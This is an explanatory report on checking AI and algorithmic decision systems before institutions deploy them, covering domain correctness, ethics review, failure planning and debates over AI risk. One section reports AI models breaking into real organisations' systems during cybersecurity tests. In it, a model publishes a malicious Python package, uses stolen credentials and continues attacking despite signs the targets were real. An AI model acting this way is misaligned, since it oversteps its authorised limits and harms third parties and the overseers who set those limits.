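# Checking AI systems before institutions use them: domain correctness, ethics review and planning for failure

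## What it means to check an AI system before an institution uses it

Hospitals, courts, police forces and welfare offices use software to help decide who gets treatment, bail, a visit from a detective or a monthly payment. Some of this software uses machine learning, which learns patterns from past cases, and some is a simple formula written by an official. Deployment means using such a system on real cases, where its output can affect people. Checking it beforehand means finding out whether its answers are right for the job, whether the institution should do the job this way at all, and what will happen when its answers are wrong.

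Deanna Amato, an Australian government worker, learned in January 2019 that the government had taken her whole tax refund of A$1,709.87. Centrelink, the welfare agency, had calculated that she owed it A$2,754 in overpaid benefits. It had sent eight letters to an address where she no longer lived and never spoken to her, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice* (2019). After she went to court, Centrelink recalculated the debt as A$1.48, according to The New Daily's *Centrelink clears robo-debt in legal case* (2019). That November, the government conceded that the debt was unlawful.

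Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* explains that the robodebt scheme averaged a benefit recipient's income over the year and compared the result with what the recipient had reported to Centrelink. This averaging could produce false debts. Suppose (the figures are invented) that someone earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses the job, and claims benefit from January to June, truthfully reporting no income. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, the wages come to A$1,000 a fortnight, even for the 13 fortnights without wages, so the scheme calculates a debt.

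Somebody would first have had to check the averaging against the Social Security Act and a few files of people who had worked for part of a year. Somebody outside the project would also have had to ask whether the agency could fairly bill former claimants and leave them to disprove the bill, when people like Amato had no duty to report a change of address once they were off benefits. And the agency would have needed a plan for following up unanswered letters before it took people's tax refunds.

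That calculation did not learn from data, and many people would hesitate to call it AI. It still belongs in this report, because a family whose payment stops is in the same position whether the cause was a neural network or a spreadsheet formula. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, a review of 283 reported failures, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) cite the observation that many "intelligent" systems in public agencies are simple models built on hand-written rules. Their cases of harm include Michigan's unemployment system, which produced over 20,000 false fraud flags. Cases involving machine learning include that of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother who spent more than five months in jail after police used facial recognition to link her to crimes in North Dakota, where she says she had never been, according to Sottile in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*.

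### Providers, deployers and the power of an institution

This report distinguishes throughout between providers and deployers, terms taken from the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. As defined in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A tax office that builds a tool and runs it on its own taxpayers is both a provider and a deployer.

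The split between provider and deployer matters because the provider defines the system's "intended purpose" in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents, while the deployer uses the system on actual cases. A hospital can buy a tool that the provider tested carefully for one kind of patient and then use it on another.

The same definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, with good reason. A parent who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot about whether she qualifies for child benefit can ask again or ring the benefits office, and the mistake affects only her, once. When HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, used travel records to look for child benefit claimants who had moved abroad, it had suspended payments on 23,794 claims by October 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle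 fraud and error* (2026). Those parents could not take their claims to another tax authority. An institution's output also has official force. It determines whether a payment or refund is made, and the result stands until someone with authority reverses it.

### The three fitness checks

An institution makes three fitness checks before it deploys an AI system. For domain correctness, the institution checks whether the system's outputs are right by the standards of the field, such as medicine or benefits law, on the cases the system will handle. In an ethics review, people other than the system's builders examine whether the use is justified, whom it burdens and on what conditions it may go ahead. For failure mitigation, the institution sets measures in advance to prevent, detect, limit and repair the harm when the system is wrong or unavailable.

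The standard in the first definition needs to be chosen carefully, because Raji and colleagues found problems with several ways of saying that a system works. "Fit for its intended use" fails as a standard when the use is impossible, such as reading criminality from a face. "Does what the vendor claims" is inadequate if the vendor has set itself too easy a test. Taking the standard from the field where the system will be used solves part of the problem. A benefits tribunal, for example, has its own views, independent of the vendor, about what counts as a correct decision.

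An invented example shows why an institution needs all three checks. A city benefits office buys a tool that compares housing support claims with payroll records and flags claims that look overpaid. Staff then suspend the flagged claims.

Suppose the tool has a sound purpose and an outside panel's approval, and anyone who loses a payment can have it restored within a day by phoning the office. If the tool counts a disability allowance as income when the law excludes it, everyone who receives that allowance is still at risk of a flag. Those who are flagged and don't call lose money they were owed. Good safeguards reduce the harm from this failure of domain correctness, but they don't fix it.

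If the rule were corrected and the telephone line kept, the tool's flags would be right in law and the office could repair its mistakes. But the tool would still read every claimant's bank transactions, including those of people nobody suspects of anything, and the typical overpayment it finds is £9. An ethics review might well refuse permission, or allow the tool only for larger sums and without the bank data.

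Suppose instead that the rule is right and the panel has approved a version that uses only payroll records. One night the payroll file arrives with each month's wages entered twice. By morning the tool has flagged 3,000 people, and staff suspend their claims in a batch, with rent due on Friday. The office has no limit on how many claims it may suspend in a day, and no one is responsible for switching the tool off.

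The checks overlap, since a broken file also produces incorrect outputs, and a system can pass each one and still be unsafe if the reviewers don't share their findings. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a US Defense Department paper, describes a robot that passes two reviews. Security testers look for common software vulnerabilities and a safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable, but neither checks whether a doctored image could make the robot move dangerously.

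### Counting right and wrong flags

Checking domain correctness usually means counting, and the counts have standard names. Suppose the benefits office runs its tool on 10,000 claims whose correct answers it already knows. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Truly overpaid | Correctly paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 true positives | 490 false positives | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 false negatives | 9,310 true negatives | 9,330 |
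| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of cases that truly have the condition the system looks for, here 200 in 10,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. Specificity is the share of the other cases that it does not flag, here 9,310 of 9,800, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. Despite the high sensitivity and specificity, it is only 180 of 670, or about 27%, so nearly three out of four people whom the tool flags have done nothing wrong and owe nothing.

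The culprit is the base rate. In general

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

If 20% of claims were overpaid instead of 2%, the same tool would flag 1,800 true cases and 400 false ones, and its positive predictive value would rise to 82%. So a provider's figure from one city may be a poor guide to how the tool will perform in another. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The tool in the table classifies 94.9% of claims correctly, while a tool that never flagged anyone would classify 98% correctly.

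### Testing the model and testing its use

The table describes only the tool, but the whole workflow affects people, including the staff who read the tool's output, the letters they send and the order of the steps. HMRC's child benefit scheme shows how much the workflow can change a tool's effects, because HMRC ran roughly the same data match twice inside different workflows.

The match compared benefit claims with airline passenger records. HMRC knew it was imprecise, because the records include people who were due to travel but cancelled. In a pilot from March to December 2024, on a random sample of 200,000 claimants, experienced staff therefore looked up each match in the payroll tax system before any payments stopped. They dropped people who still had a job in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC opened enquiries on 3,656 claimants, suspended their payments, and judged 61% of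 them ineligible.

That 61% is a real positive predictive value for the match and the payroll check combined. It also shows the effect of the base rate. About 1,400 eligible claimants lost payments out of nearly 200,000 in the sample, so specificity was above 99%, yet about four in ten suspensions fell on people entitled to the money. Sensitivity is unknown because HMRC did not investigate claimants the match didn't flag. The 61% may be too high, because HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, and Amato's eight letters show that a missing reply is weak evidence of ineligibility.

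The experienced staff were not available in time for the August 2025 rollout, so HMRC used temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too hard for them and moved it to the end of the process, after claims had been suspended. The opening letter for travellers to most of Europe grew from six pages to 14, with over 70 questions. The travel period covered by the match also grew from 12 months to five years, which HMRC noticed only afterwards. By April 2026, HMRC had confirmed 59% of the 23,794 suspended claims as eligible and 38% as fraudulent or incorrect.

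Losing the payroll check may explain only about seven points of the fall from 61% to 38%. When the National Audit Office put the people whom the check had removed back into the pilot's figures, it got 54%. Something else would have to explain the remaining 16 points. HMRC's explanation is that it later let people confirm their eligibility by telephone, without documents. The longer travel period may also have contributed. The auditors warn that the two stages are hard to compare, and so much changed at once that nobody can separate the causes with confidence.

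Sharna Vincent had booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 but was too ill to go. Two years later, HMRC wrote that she had left the country and that it was stopping her child benefit, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*. She had worked for the same company for 30 years, which a payroll check is designed to find, and a 12-month search would probably not have covered her trip. Jess Paine, who had also missed a flight, is self-employed, so the payroll check would have been less likely to help her.

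HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, made every suspension. That is a fair point about law and responsibility, but staff who see only the travel match can do little to correct it. HMRC had also assessed the burden on eligible claimants in advance, and correctly estimated that the scheme would affect less than 1% of all recipients. It suspended about 14,000 eligible claims, which is around 0.2% of the 6.9 million families who receive the benefit. But a reviewer needed to see the share of suspended claims that were eligible, which was 59%.

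The jailing of Angela Lipps is a somewhat similar case. The software produced a possible match, and police and a court decided to arrest her based on it. The Fargo police chief apologised in March 2026, after discovering that the match had come from a nearby department's software and not from a state database (MPR News, *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, 2026). A laboratory score for matching photographs would not have shown which database detectives would use or how much weight they would give the result.

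### Validation, audit and assurance

Validation is the narrowest of three common, loosely used terms for checking an AI system. It means measuring the system's performance against a reference standard, the set of answers that count as right, such as expert diagnoses or correctly decided claims. Local validation does this on the deploying institution's own cases and data. However, machine-learning engineers and the AI Act use "validation data" for the data on which developers tune a model, and "testing data" for the data used in the independent evaluation. A provider's "validation accuracy" may therefore come from cases that helped shape the model, and such figures tend to overstate performance.

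*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) borrows the distinction between audit and assurance from accounting, where an auditor checks a firm's books and someone giving assurance also looks at how the firm produces them. An AI audit mostly examines what a system has done, usually after deployment, and looks for breaches of a rule or norm. Assurance, which can include an audit, examines both the outcomes and the process behind them, from design through use, and aims to fix problems as they come up.

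Kapusta and colleagues define assurance as grounds for enough confidence that a system, within its defined scope, will achieve what people want from it without unacceptable risk for as long as it is in use. The evidence often takes the form of an assurance case, a structured argument for that claim. No system is free of risk, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for all of this checking, and the terms overlap in practice too. HMRC's internal audit of the child benefit scheme, finished in December 2025, was largely about process. It found that the scheme had no senior owner and that nobody had formally assessed the risk of moving the payroll check. Assurance could have identified both problems in May 2025, when staff agreed the change at a workshop, three months before the first suspensions.

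## Is unchecked deployment the main risk from AI?

Much of the public worry about AI concerns systems that escape human control or help someone build a weapon. A rival line of argument starts from cases like Amato's tax refund:

1. AI does its harm when an institution puts it to work on real cases.
2. Many of the systems that institutions put to work do not do what their providers or owners claim.
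3. An institution repeats an error across all its cases and makes the result hard to contest.
4. Checks that would catch many of these errors exist, and institutions often skip them.

People conclude from these premises either that unchecked deployment is a serious risk that gets too little attention or, more strongly, that it is the main risk from AI. If the premises are true, they come close to establishing the first conclusion. They can't establish the second, because none of them is about how this risk compares with others. The second conclusion needs a fifth premise, that no other risk from AI is larger, and most of the dispute is about whether that premise is true.

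### Systems that do not work

Raji and colleagues argued for the second premise in 2022. They objected to the "functionality assumption", the habit of debating whether an AI system is fair, explainable or dangerous while taking for granted that it works. Both critics and sellers of AI do this. For example, auditors of hiring software mostly check whether it selects enough people from protected groups, and rarely check whether its scores are valid. Campaigners warned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica could manipulate voters through their personality profiles, although its profiles were barely better than chance.

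A system has to work before an institution can weigh its benefits against any harm to privacy or fairness. New York's transit authority went ahead with a facial recognition programme even though the pilot had a reported error rate of 100%.

To show how AI fails, Raji and colleagues started from a crowdsourced database of over 800 incidents and controversies. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which someone had presented the technology as AI, machine learning or data-driven, and the reported harm came from a failure of the technology itself. They sorted the failures into four categories.

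| Family | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | The data cannot reveal what the system is supposed to predict | Predicting crime from police records, which depend on where police patrol and what victims report |
| Engineering failures | Bad design, bad implementation or missing safety features | Idaho's formula for disability assistance, whose developers had to throw out two-thirds of their records as faulty |
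| Failures after deployment | New conditions, deliberate attacks or uses nobody planned for | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches |
| Communication failures | False or misleading claims about what the system can do | Amazon promoted face recognition with a confidence threshold of 80% or 85%, then said police should use 95% or 99% |

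One of the engineering failures supports several premises. After the BBC found international students cheating on English tests for UK visas, the testing company ran voice recognition on the recordings to look for people who had sat the test for someone else. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office had nobody who could validate these results and started cancelling visas without an expert opinion. Experts later estimated the error rate at between 1% and 30%. If those rates apply to the invalid results, between about 340 and 10,000 honest tests were counted as fraud. About 12,500 people appealed against their immigration decisions and 3,600 won, though only a fraction of them did so by disproving the accusation.

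Contesting a result was also hard in Idaho, where the officials who reviewed appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the formula. Michigan's unemployment system falsely flagged Brian Russell, among others, for fraud. He filed for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. When a caseworker misreads the law, a colleague may still get the same kind of file right, but an error in a formula affects every file of that kind.

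The 283 cases show that these failures happen in many forms and hurt people. They don't show how often systems fail, because Raji and colleagues selected cases of failure and did not count the systems that worked. If institutions ran 1,000 such systems in that decade, 283 failures would be a rate of 28%. If they ran 100,000, it would be under 0.3%. The true number of failures must be higher than the reported number, since someone whose application was rejected because of a faulty score may never find out why. The sample also ends in 2021, before the current generation of far more capable language models, so it is weaker evidence about the products of 2026, though plenty of institutions still run the older kind.

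### Slow adoption and skipped checks

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend something close to the first premise. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools under human control. They argue that after a new method is invented, it still has to be turned into a product, and people and organisations have to change how they work to use it. Because they think the benefits and risks arise mainly at that later stage, they favour making society resilient over taking drastic measures against superintelligence. They think such measures would do more harm than good if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

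They also have a practical reason for looking at systems in use, which is that test scores are a poor guide to usefulness. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam tests remembering and applying legal knowledge, which language models are good at, and a high score is weak evidence that a model can prepare a filing for a client. They think the only sure way to judge usefulness is to build the application and try it with professionals in realistic conditions.

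But Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that organisations adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. They compiled about 50 machine learning applications that make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as criminal risk scores and predictions of child maltreatment. Most used decades-old statistical techniques because safety concerns, often backed by regulators, had kept complex models out. If that is right, it seems odd to complain that institutions adopt AI too fast.

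These claims conflict less once it is clear which systems each one is about. Modern methods spread slowly, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that simple ones have proliferated. Centrelink, for example, averaged people's wages using existing methods. Slow deployment can also be careless. HMRC spent ten months of 2024 on a pilot, but still put the payroll check after the suspensions when it expanded the scheme.

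I don't think that removes all of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of why hospitals hesitate is a sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a health records company. It looked accurate in internal tests, then missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer. Yet Raji and colleagues report that hundreds of hospitals were using the tool, which is hard to reconcile with strong limits on the speed of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor's figures on general use are also getting old. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of work hours, and US federal agencies have since reported many more uses. Faster adoption gives institutions less time to learn from each other's mistakes, which makes skipped checks matter more.

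### Loss of control, misuse and the worst case

A faulty benefits system can ruin thousands of lives, but a government can switch it off and pay people back. If an AI system escaped human control, or helped someone release an engineered disease, millions might die and the harm might be irreversible. This is the main reason for rejecting the strong conclusion. A long list of past failures doesn't weaken it, because observed harm is a poor measure of the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. If ten years passed without one, and the risk were the same every year, the yearly probability could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level, since (1 − 0.26)¹⁰ is about 0.05. The risk is also unlikely to stay the same as the systems become more capable.

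Misuse fits the four premises especially badly. The second premise is that systems don't work, but a criminal's system is dangerous because it works. A hospital could run every fitness check on its own tools, and an attacker could still use someone else's just as easily. Smith (2025) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had thwarted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including surveillance, fraud and biological misuse.

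Raji and colleagues' 2022 argument that worry about loss of control is "extremely premature" is now out of date. They reasoned that AI has to work at all before it can be dangerous by working too well. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

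Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. An internal research model stopped its attack once it worked out that the target was real, but usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode.

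In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It then reran parts of the Mythos 5 episode with stronger clues that the targets were real. The model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate UK government test where the testers had deliberately given it internet access, so accidental access can't explain all of the behaviour.

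These systems work well enough to do damage that nobody asked for, so the worry is no longer premature. But the incidents are far from humanity losing control. The models kept to their assigned tasks, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step towards catastrophe does not support the whole path, which would also require the harm to spread and every attempt to stop it or recover from it to fail.

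The incidents also count against the first premise, since they happened in tests, before the institution meant the models to act on anything real. The checks that a hospital makes on a triage tool would not have stopped Mythos 5. A defender of the strong conclusion could reply that the tests clearly lacked failure mitigation. Anthropic believes that properly isolated test environments would have prevented the incidents, and Sienicki and Sienicki include organisational failure and competitive deployment among the routes to catastrophe. That is a fair point, but it stretches "unchecked deployment" to cover almost anything that could go wrong with AI, which makes the strong conclusion true by definition and useless as guidance.

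### How experts rank the risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts rate anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and revise their own. There were three rounds in late 2025. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. These five risks had the highest average severity.

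| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, current practices | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Unchecked deployment is not one of the 24 risks but is spread across several, including discrimination, lack of capability or robustness, and competitive dynamics, which covers developers and states that rush out unsafe and error-prone systems. Overreliance and unsafe use, one of the risks closest to unchecked deployment, ranked only 20th by severity, though it ranked eighth when the experts each picked their top three concerns. That seems to count against the strong conclusion, but the parts of unchecked deployment might rank a good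 deal higher if they were combined.

The percentages should also be given somewhat less weight. Saeri and colleagues chose experts for their knowledge of AI risk, not their forecasting record, and they acknowledge that volunteers for such a survey may be unusually worried. Experts rated severity only in their own areas, so the numbers in different rows come from different groups. Still, the worst cases would matter unless the estimates were far too high.

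Saeri and colleagues also disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about where to act. They argue that anything a deployer does about the most severe harms would come too late or on too small a scale, and their experts gave most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. That seems right for weapons but wrong for welfare benefits, because a developer in California has no way of knowing how a particular office treats a disability allowance.

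### The cost of waiting

Even the modest conclusion has a drawback, because checks take time. If a system is better than current practice, people go without its benefits for every month an institution spends checking it.

The objection is strongest in medicine. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases. General physicians got 36% right with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. If those emergency results carried over to a department with 1,000 such patients a month, delaying the system for a three-month check would mean 990 fewer correct diagnoses. Anyone who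 recommends the check should be able to explain how it would benefit those patients.

The results may not carry over in full. Microsoft compared its system with generalists, but specialists or teams normally handle cases as hard as the 304. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish whether patients would end up healthier. Microsoft plans to compare the system's recommendations with those of doctors at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, according to Begeek's *DxO : l’IA de Microsoft affiche des résultats prometteurs pour le diagnostic médical* (2026). That should help a lot, although a good result at a Boston teaching hospital would not establish that the system works as well at a small rural one.

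A bigger problem is that an average can hide a group for whom the system is worse. In this invented example, the totals match Microsoft's emergency results.

| Patients | Number | AI correct | Staff correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75 | 160 | 144 (90%) | 72 (45%) |
| 75 and over | 40 | 16 (40%) | 22 (55%) |
| All | 200 | 160 (80%) | 94 (47%) |

A ward for older patients that bought the system because of the bottom row would see its accuracy fall from 55% to 40%. The published averages don't rule this out, but the ward could check by testing the system on its own past cases.

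On the other hand, the staff in this example are wrong more than half the time, and nobody required them to pass a fitness check. An institution can always ask for another study. Narayanan and Kapoor, who do not advocate rapid adoption, see credible concerns that rules for high-risk AI could lead to "runaway bureaucracy".

A rough calculation helps to decide how much checking is worth the wait. Let *p* be the chance that the system is unfit for this ward, *b* the monthly benefit if it is fit, and *h* the monthly harm if it isn't. The check takes *m* months, and without it the ward would need *d* months to notice the harm and stop. Assuming that the check reliably catches an unfit system, it is worth doing when

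*p* × *h* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *b* × *m*.

Suppose a fit system would do as much good each month as an unfit one would do harm, the check takes two months, and the ward would otherwise take a year to notice a problem. Then the check is worthwhile if the chance that the system is unfit is above about 14%. If the ward would notice within a month, the threshold rises to 67%. The benefit lost to delay is therefore a good reason for quick checks, close monitoring and trials in stages, which let some patients benefit while the ward is still learning. It is a much weaker reason to skip the checks, especially where the harm is hard to undo. It is weaker still for a system like Centrelink's, where the agency would have gained its money a little sooner and the mistakes harmed people like Amato.

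### Facts and values in the dispute

Better evidence could settle much of this. Researchers could count how many systems institutions run and how many fail, which would give a failure rate that can't be calculated from the 283 cases alone. They could also measure how fast hospitals and agencies adopt new models, and how often those models take harmful actions that nobody requested.

Whether the two kinds of risk compete for attention is also a factual question. Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does today. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) find no evidence for one of this argument's central claims, that such talk drives hype and investment. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment and for much of the worry. More money could also pay for work on both problems. If they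 are right, it matters much less which risk is the main one.

Other disagreements would remain even with perfect data. Suppose two officials agree that there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill a million people, and that faulty medical systems will certainly kill 10,000 over the same period. The expected number of deaths is the same, but one official wants to deal with the certain deaths first, while the other cares more about the catastrophe because a society might never recover from it. Saeri and colleagues had to make a similar judgement to build their scale, which puts a million deaths on the same level as permanent authoritarian rule. They concede that permanent authoritarian rule might belong nearer to 100 million deaths.

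The strong conclusion depends on favourable answers to both kinds of question, and at the moment it doesn't have them. The modest conclusion requires much less. However likely its staff think engineered diseases are, a benefits office can do very little about them, but it can check whether its own tool counts a disability allowance as income.

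## Defining the task and checking that the rule is right

Before a benefits office can check whether its tool handles a disability allowance correctly, somebody has to write down what the tool is for. One page is usually enough. It should state the decision, the people affected, the output, what staff will do with it, and how the institution makes the decision today. The page for the invented office with the overpayment tool might look like this.

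| | Too vague to test | Possible to test |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Manage payment risk | Whether to open an enquiry into a housing support claim |
| People affected | Customers | 10,000 claimants, of whom 1,500 receive a disability allowance |
| Output | A risk score | Whether the office paid at least £50 too much in the past year |
| What staff do | Take the score into account | Check payroll, then phone; no payment stops before the claimant answers |
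| Present process | Manual review | Officers check 400 random claims a month and find about eight overpayments |

A committee could easily approve a vague task definition, but nobody could then show that the tool had failed to meet it. Suppose the office asks for a tool that finds "high-risk claims", and the tool flags 100. Staff find a mistake of some kind in 60 of them, an overpayment in 27, an overpayment of at least £50 in nine, and fraud in one. The positive predictive value is 60%, 27%, 9% or 1%, depending on what "high-risk" means, which the office never decided. The vendor will probably quote the 60%, although some of those mistakes are underpayments, where the office owes the claimant money. More testing won't help until the office defines "high-risk", because every test depends on that definition.

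*De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains why competent managers write purposes like this. Managers are used to staff who fill the gaps in an instruction with common sense, which software doesn't do. The developers may also not know the field and can misread what the managers want. The paper also advises asking whether to use AI for the job at all before asking how.

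The last row of the table can take the most work. Human decisions are often biased and inconsistent, and as Caetano and colleagues point out, an organisation that has never measured them may not know how good they are. Suppose two officers separately check the same 50 claims and disagree about ten. A tool that agrees with one of them 80% of the time is then doing about as well as a colleague would, although 80% would look poor without that comparison.

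### Measuring the thing that matters

A precisely defined output can still be the wrong one. Researchers use "construct" for what an institution cares about and "target" for the recorded quantity that the system predicts. A target has construct validity if it measures the construct. When the construct is hard to observe, developers use a proxy, a target that stands in for it.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes an employer whose system predicts how long applicants would stay in a job. The employer treats a short predicted stay as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. But people also leave because conditions are bad or because someone offers them more money, so even with a perfectly accurate forecast, the employer would not know whether an applicant is diligent.

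The best-known proxy failure comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that gave extra help to people with complex illnesses. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, and its inputs did not include race. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared Black and white patients who had the same score, using the scores, costs and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

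The algorithm did well at its task of predicting costs. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same, but the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Among people with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less, in part because they had worse access to care, so the algorithm underestimated how sick they were.

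To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the manufacturer on a new target that combined cost with health. In a national dataset, the new target reduced the excess illness of Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84%.

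Cost is a reasonable target for an insurer predicting its spending, but it became a bad one when hospitals used it to decide who needed help. A written task definition should expose this kind of change. The number of chronic conditions is a proxy too, since a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it appears in the records. If Black patients also had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap was larger.

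More data of the same kind doesn't cure a bad proxy. Suppose two districts each record ten arrests a month. In one, people commit 100 offences and police make an arrest for one in ten. In the other, people commit 20 and police make an arrest for every second one. The arrest records are identical, so a model trained on them cannot tell which district has more crime, however many months it covers. Mukundan and colleagues put this generally. If *o* is what the records contain and *z* is the hidden quantity, then any assumed link *q*(*z* | *o*) gives a joint distribution

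*p*(*o*) × *q*(*z* | *o*)

that fits the records exactly as well as any other. Only outside evidence can choose between them, such as a survey that asks residents whether they have been victims of crime.

Some targets are sound. Diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, visibly damages the retina, so an eye specialist can recognise it from a photograph, and specialists' gradings make a sensible reference standard. An institution can check a doubtful proxy as Obermeyer and colleagues did, by taking a sample of people for whom it can measure the construct properly, grouping them by score, and seeing whether people with the same score are alike on that construct.

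### Predictions that may never be good enough

Sometimes nobody can find a good target, because the outcome lies in the future and depends on things that no record contains. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that this and related problems undermine predictive optimisation, the use of machine learning to predict someone's future and make a decision about them based on the prediction. The term covers COMPAS, which US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, but not software that applies written welfare rules.

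They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and examined eight consequential ones, including tools for hiring, lending and predicting child maltreatment. They raised seven objections to each, including the proxy problem and the objection that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. For example, a student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, and extra tutoring would not keep her enrolled. Training data can also come from places unlike those where the tool is used. Some jurisdictions that use a pre-trial tool called the Public Safety Assessment have a violent reoffending rate less than a tenth of the rate in its training data, so its thresholds lead them to detain too many people.

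Three more objections concern the people being scored. They can often manipulate the inputs, and they can rarely contest the result without a costly appeals process that uses up the promised savings. If two groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated but imperfect score can't have the same false positive rate for both.

The last objection is that social outcomes are hard to predict. Wang and colleagues cite research in which COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. A simple formula with two inputs was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which had access to 137.

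Wang and colleagues found full or partial evidence for all 56 combinations of objection and case. They conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers and institutions should have to justify them before use, rather than critics having to prove harm afterwards. The result is weaker than it sounds because partial evidence can mean a study of a similar product or the researchers' own analysis, and all seven entries for a life insurance tool rest on partial evidence. Wang and colleagues largely blame companies for publishing very little, which seems fair, but some objections remain unproven for some tools.

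One reply is that judges can't see the future either. A judge also learns about crime through arrests, and never finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgement as noisy, costly and biased. The COMPAS result shows only that untrained people did about as well as the software, which is weak support for human judges. An employer who replaced a hiring score with interviews would still need someone to validate the interviews, as Mukundan and colleagues note.

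This reply is strong when the institution has to make a prediction. If a judge must decide today whether a defendant is likely to come back to court, it makes sense to ask whether the judge or the tool makes fewer mistakes, and who suffers from them. The reply is much weaker when the institution doesn't have to predict. A college with 500 qualified applicants for 100 places could draw lots, and a court worried about missed hearings could help defendants get to them.

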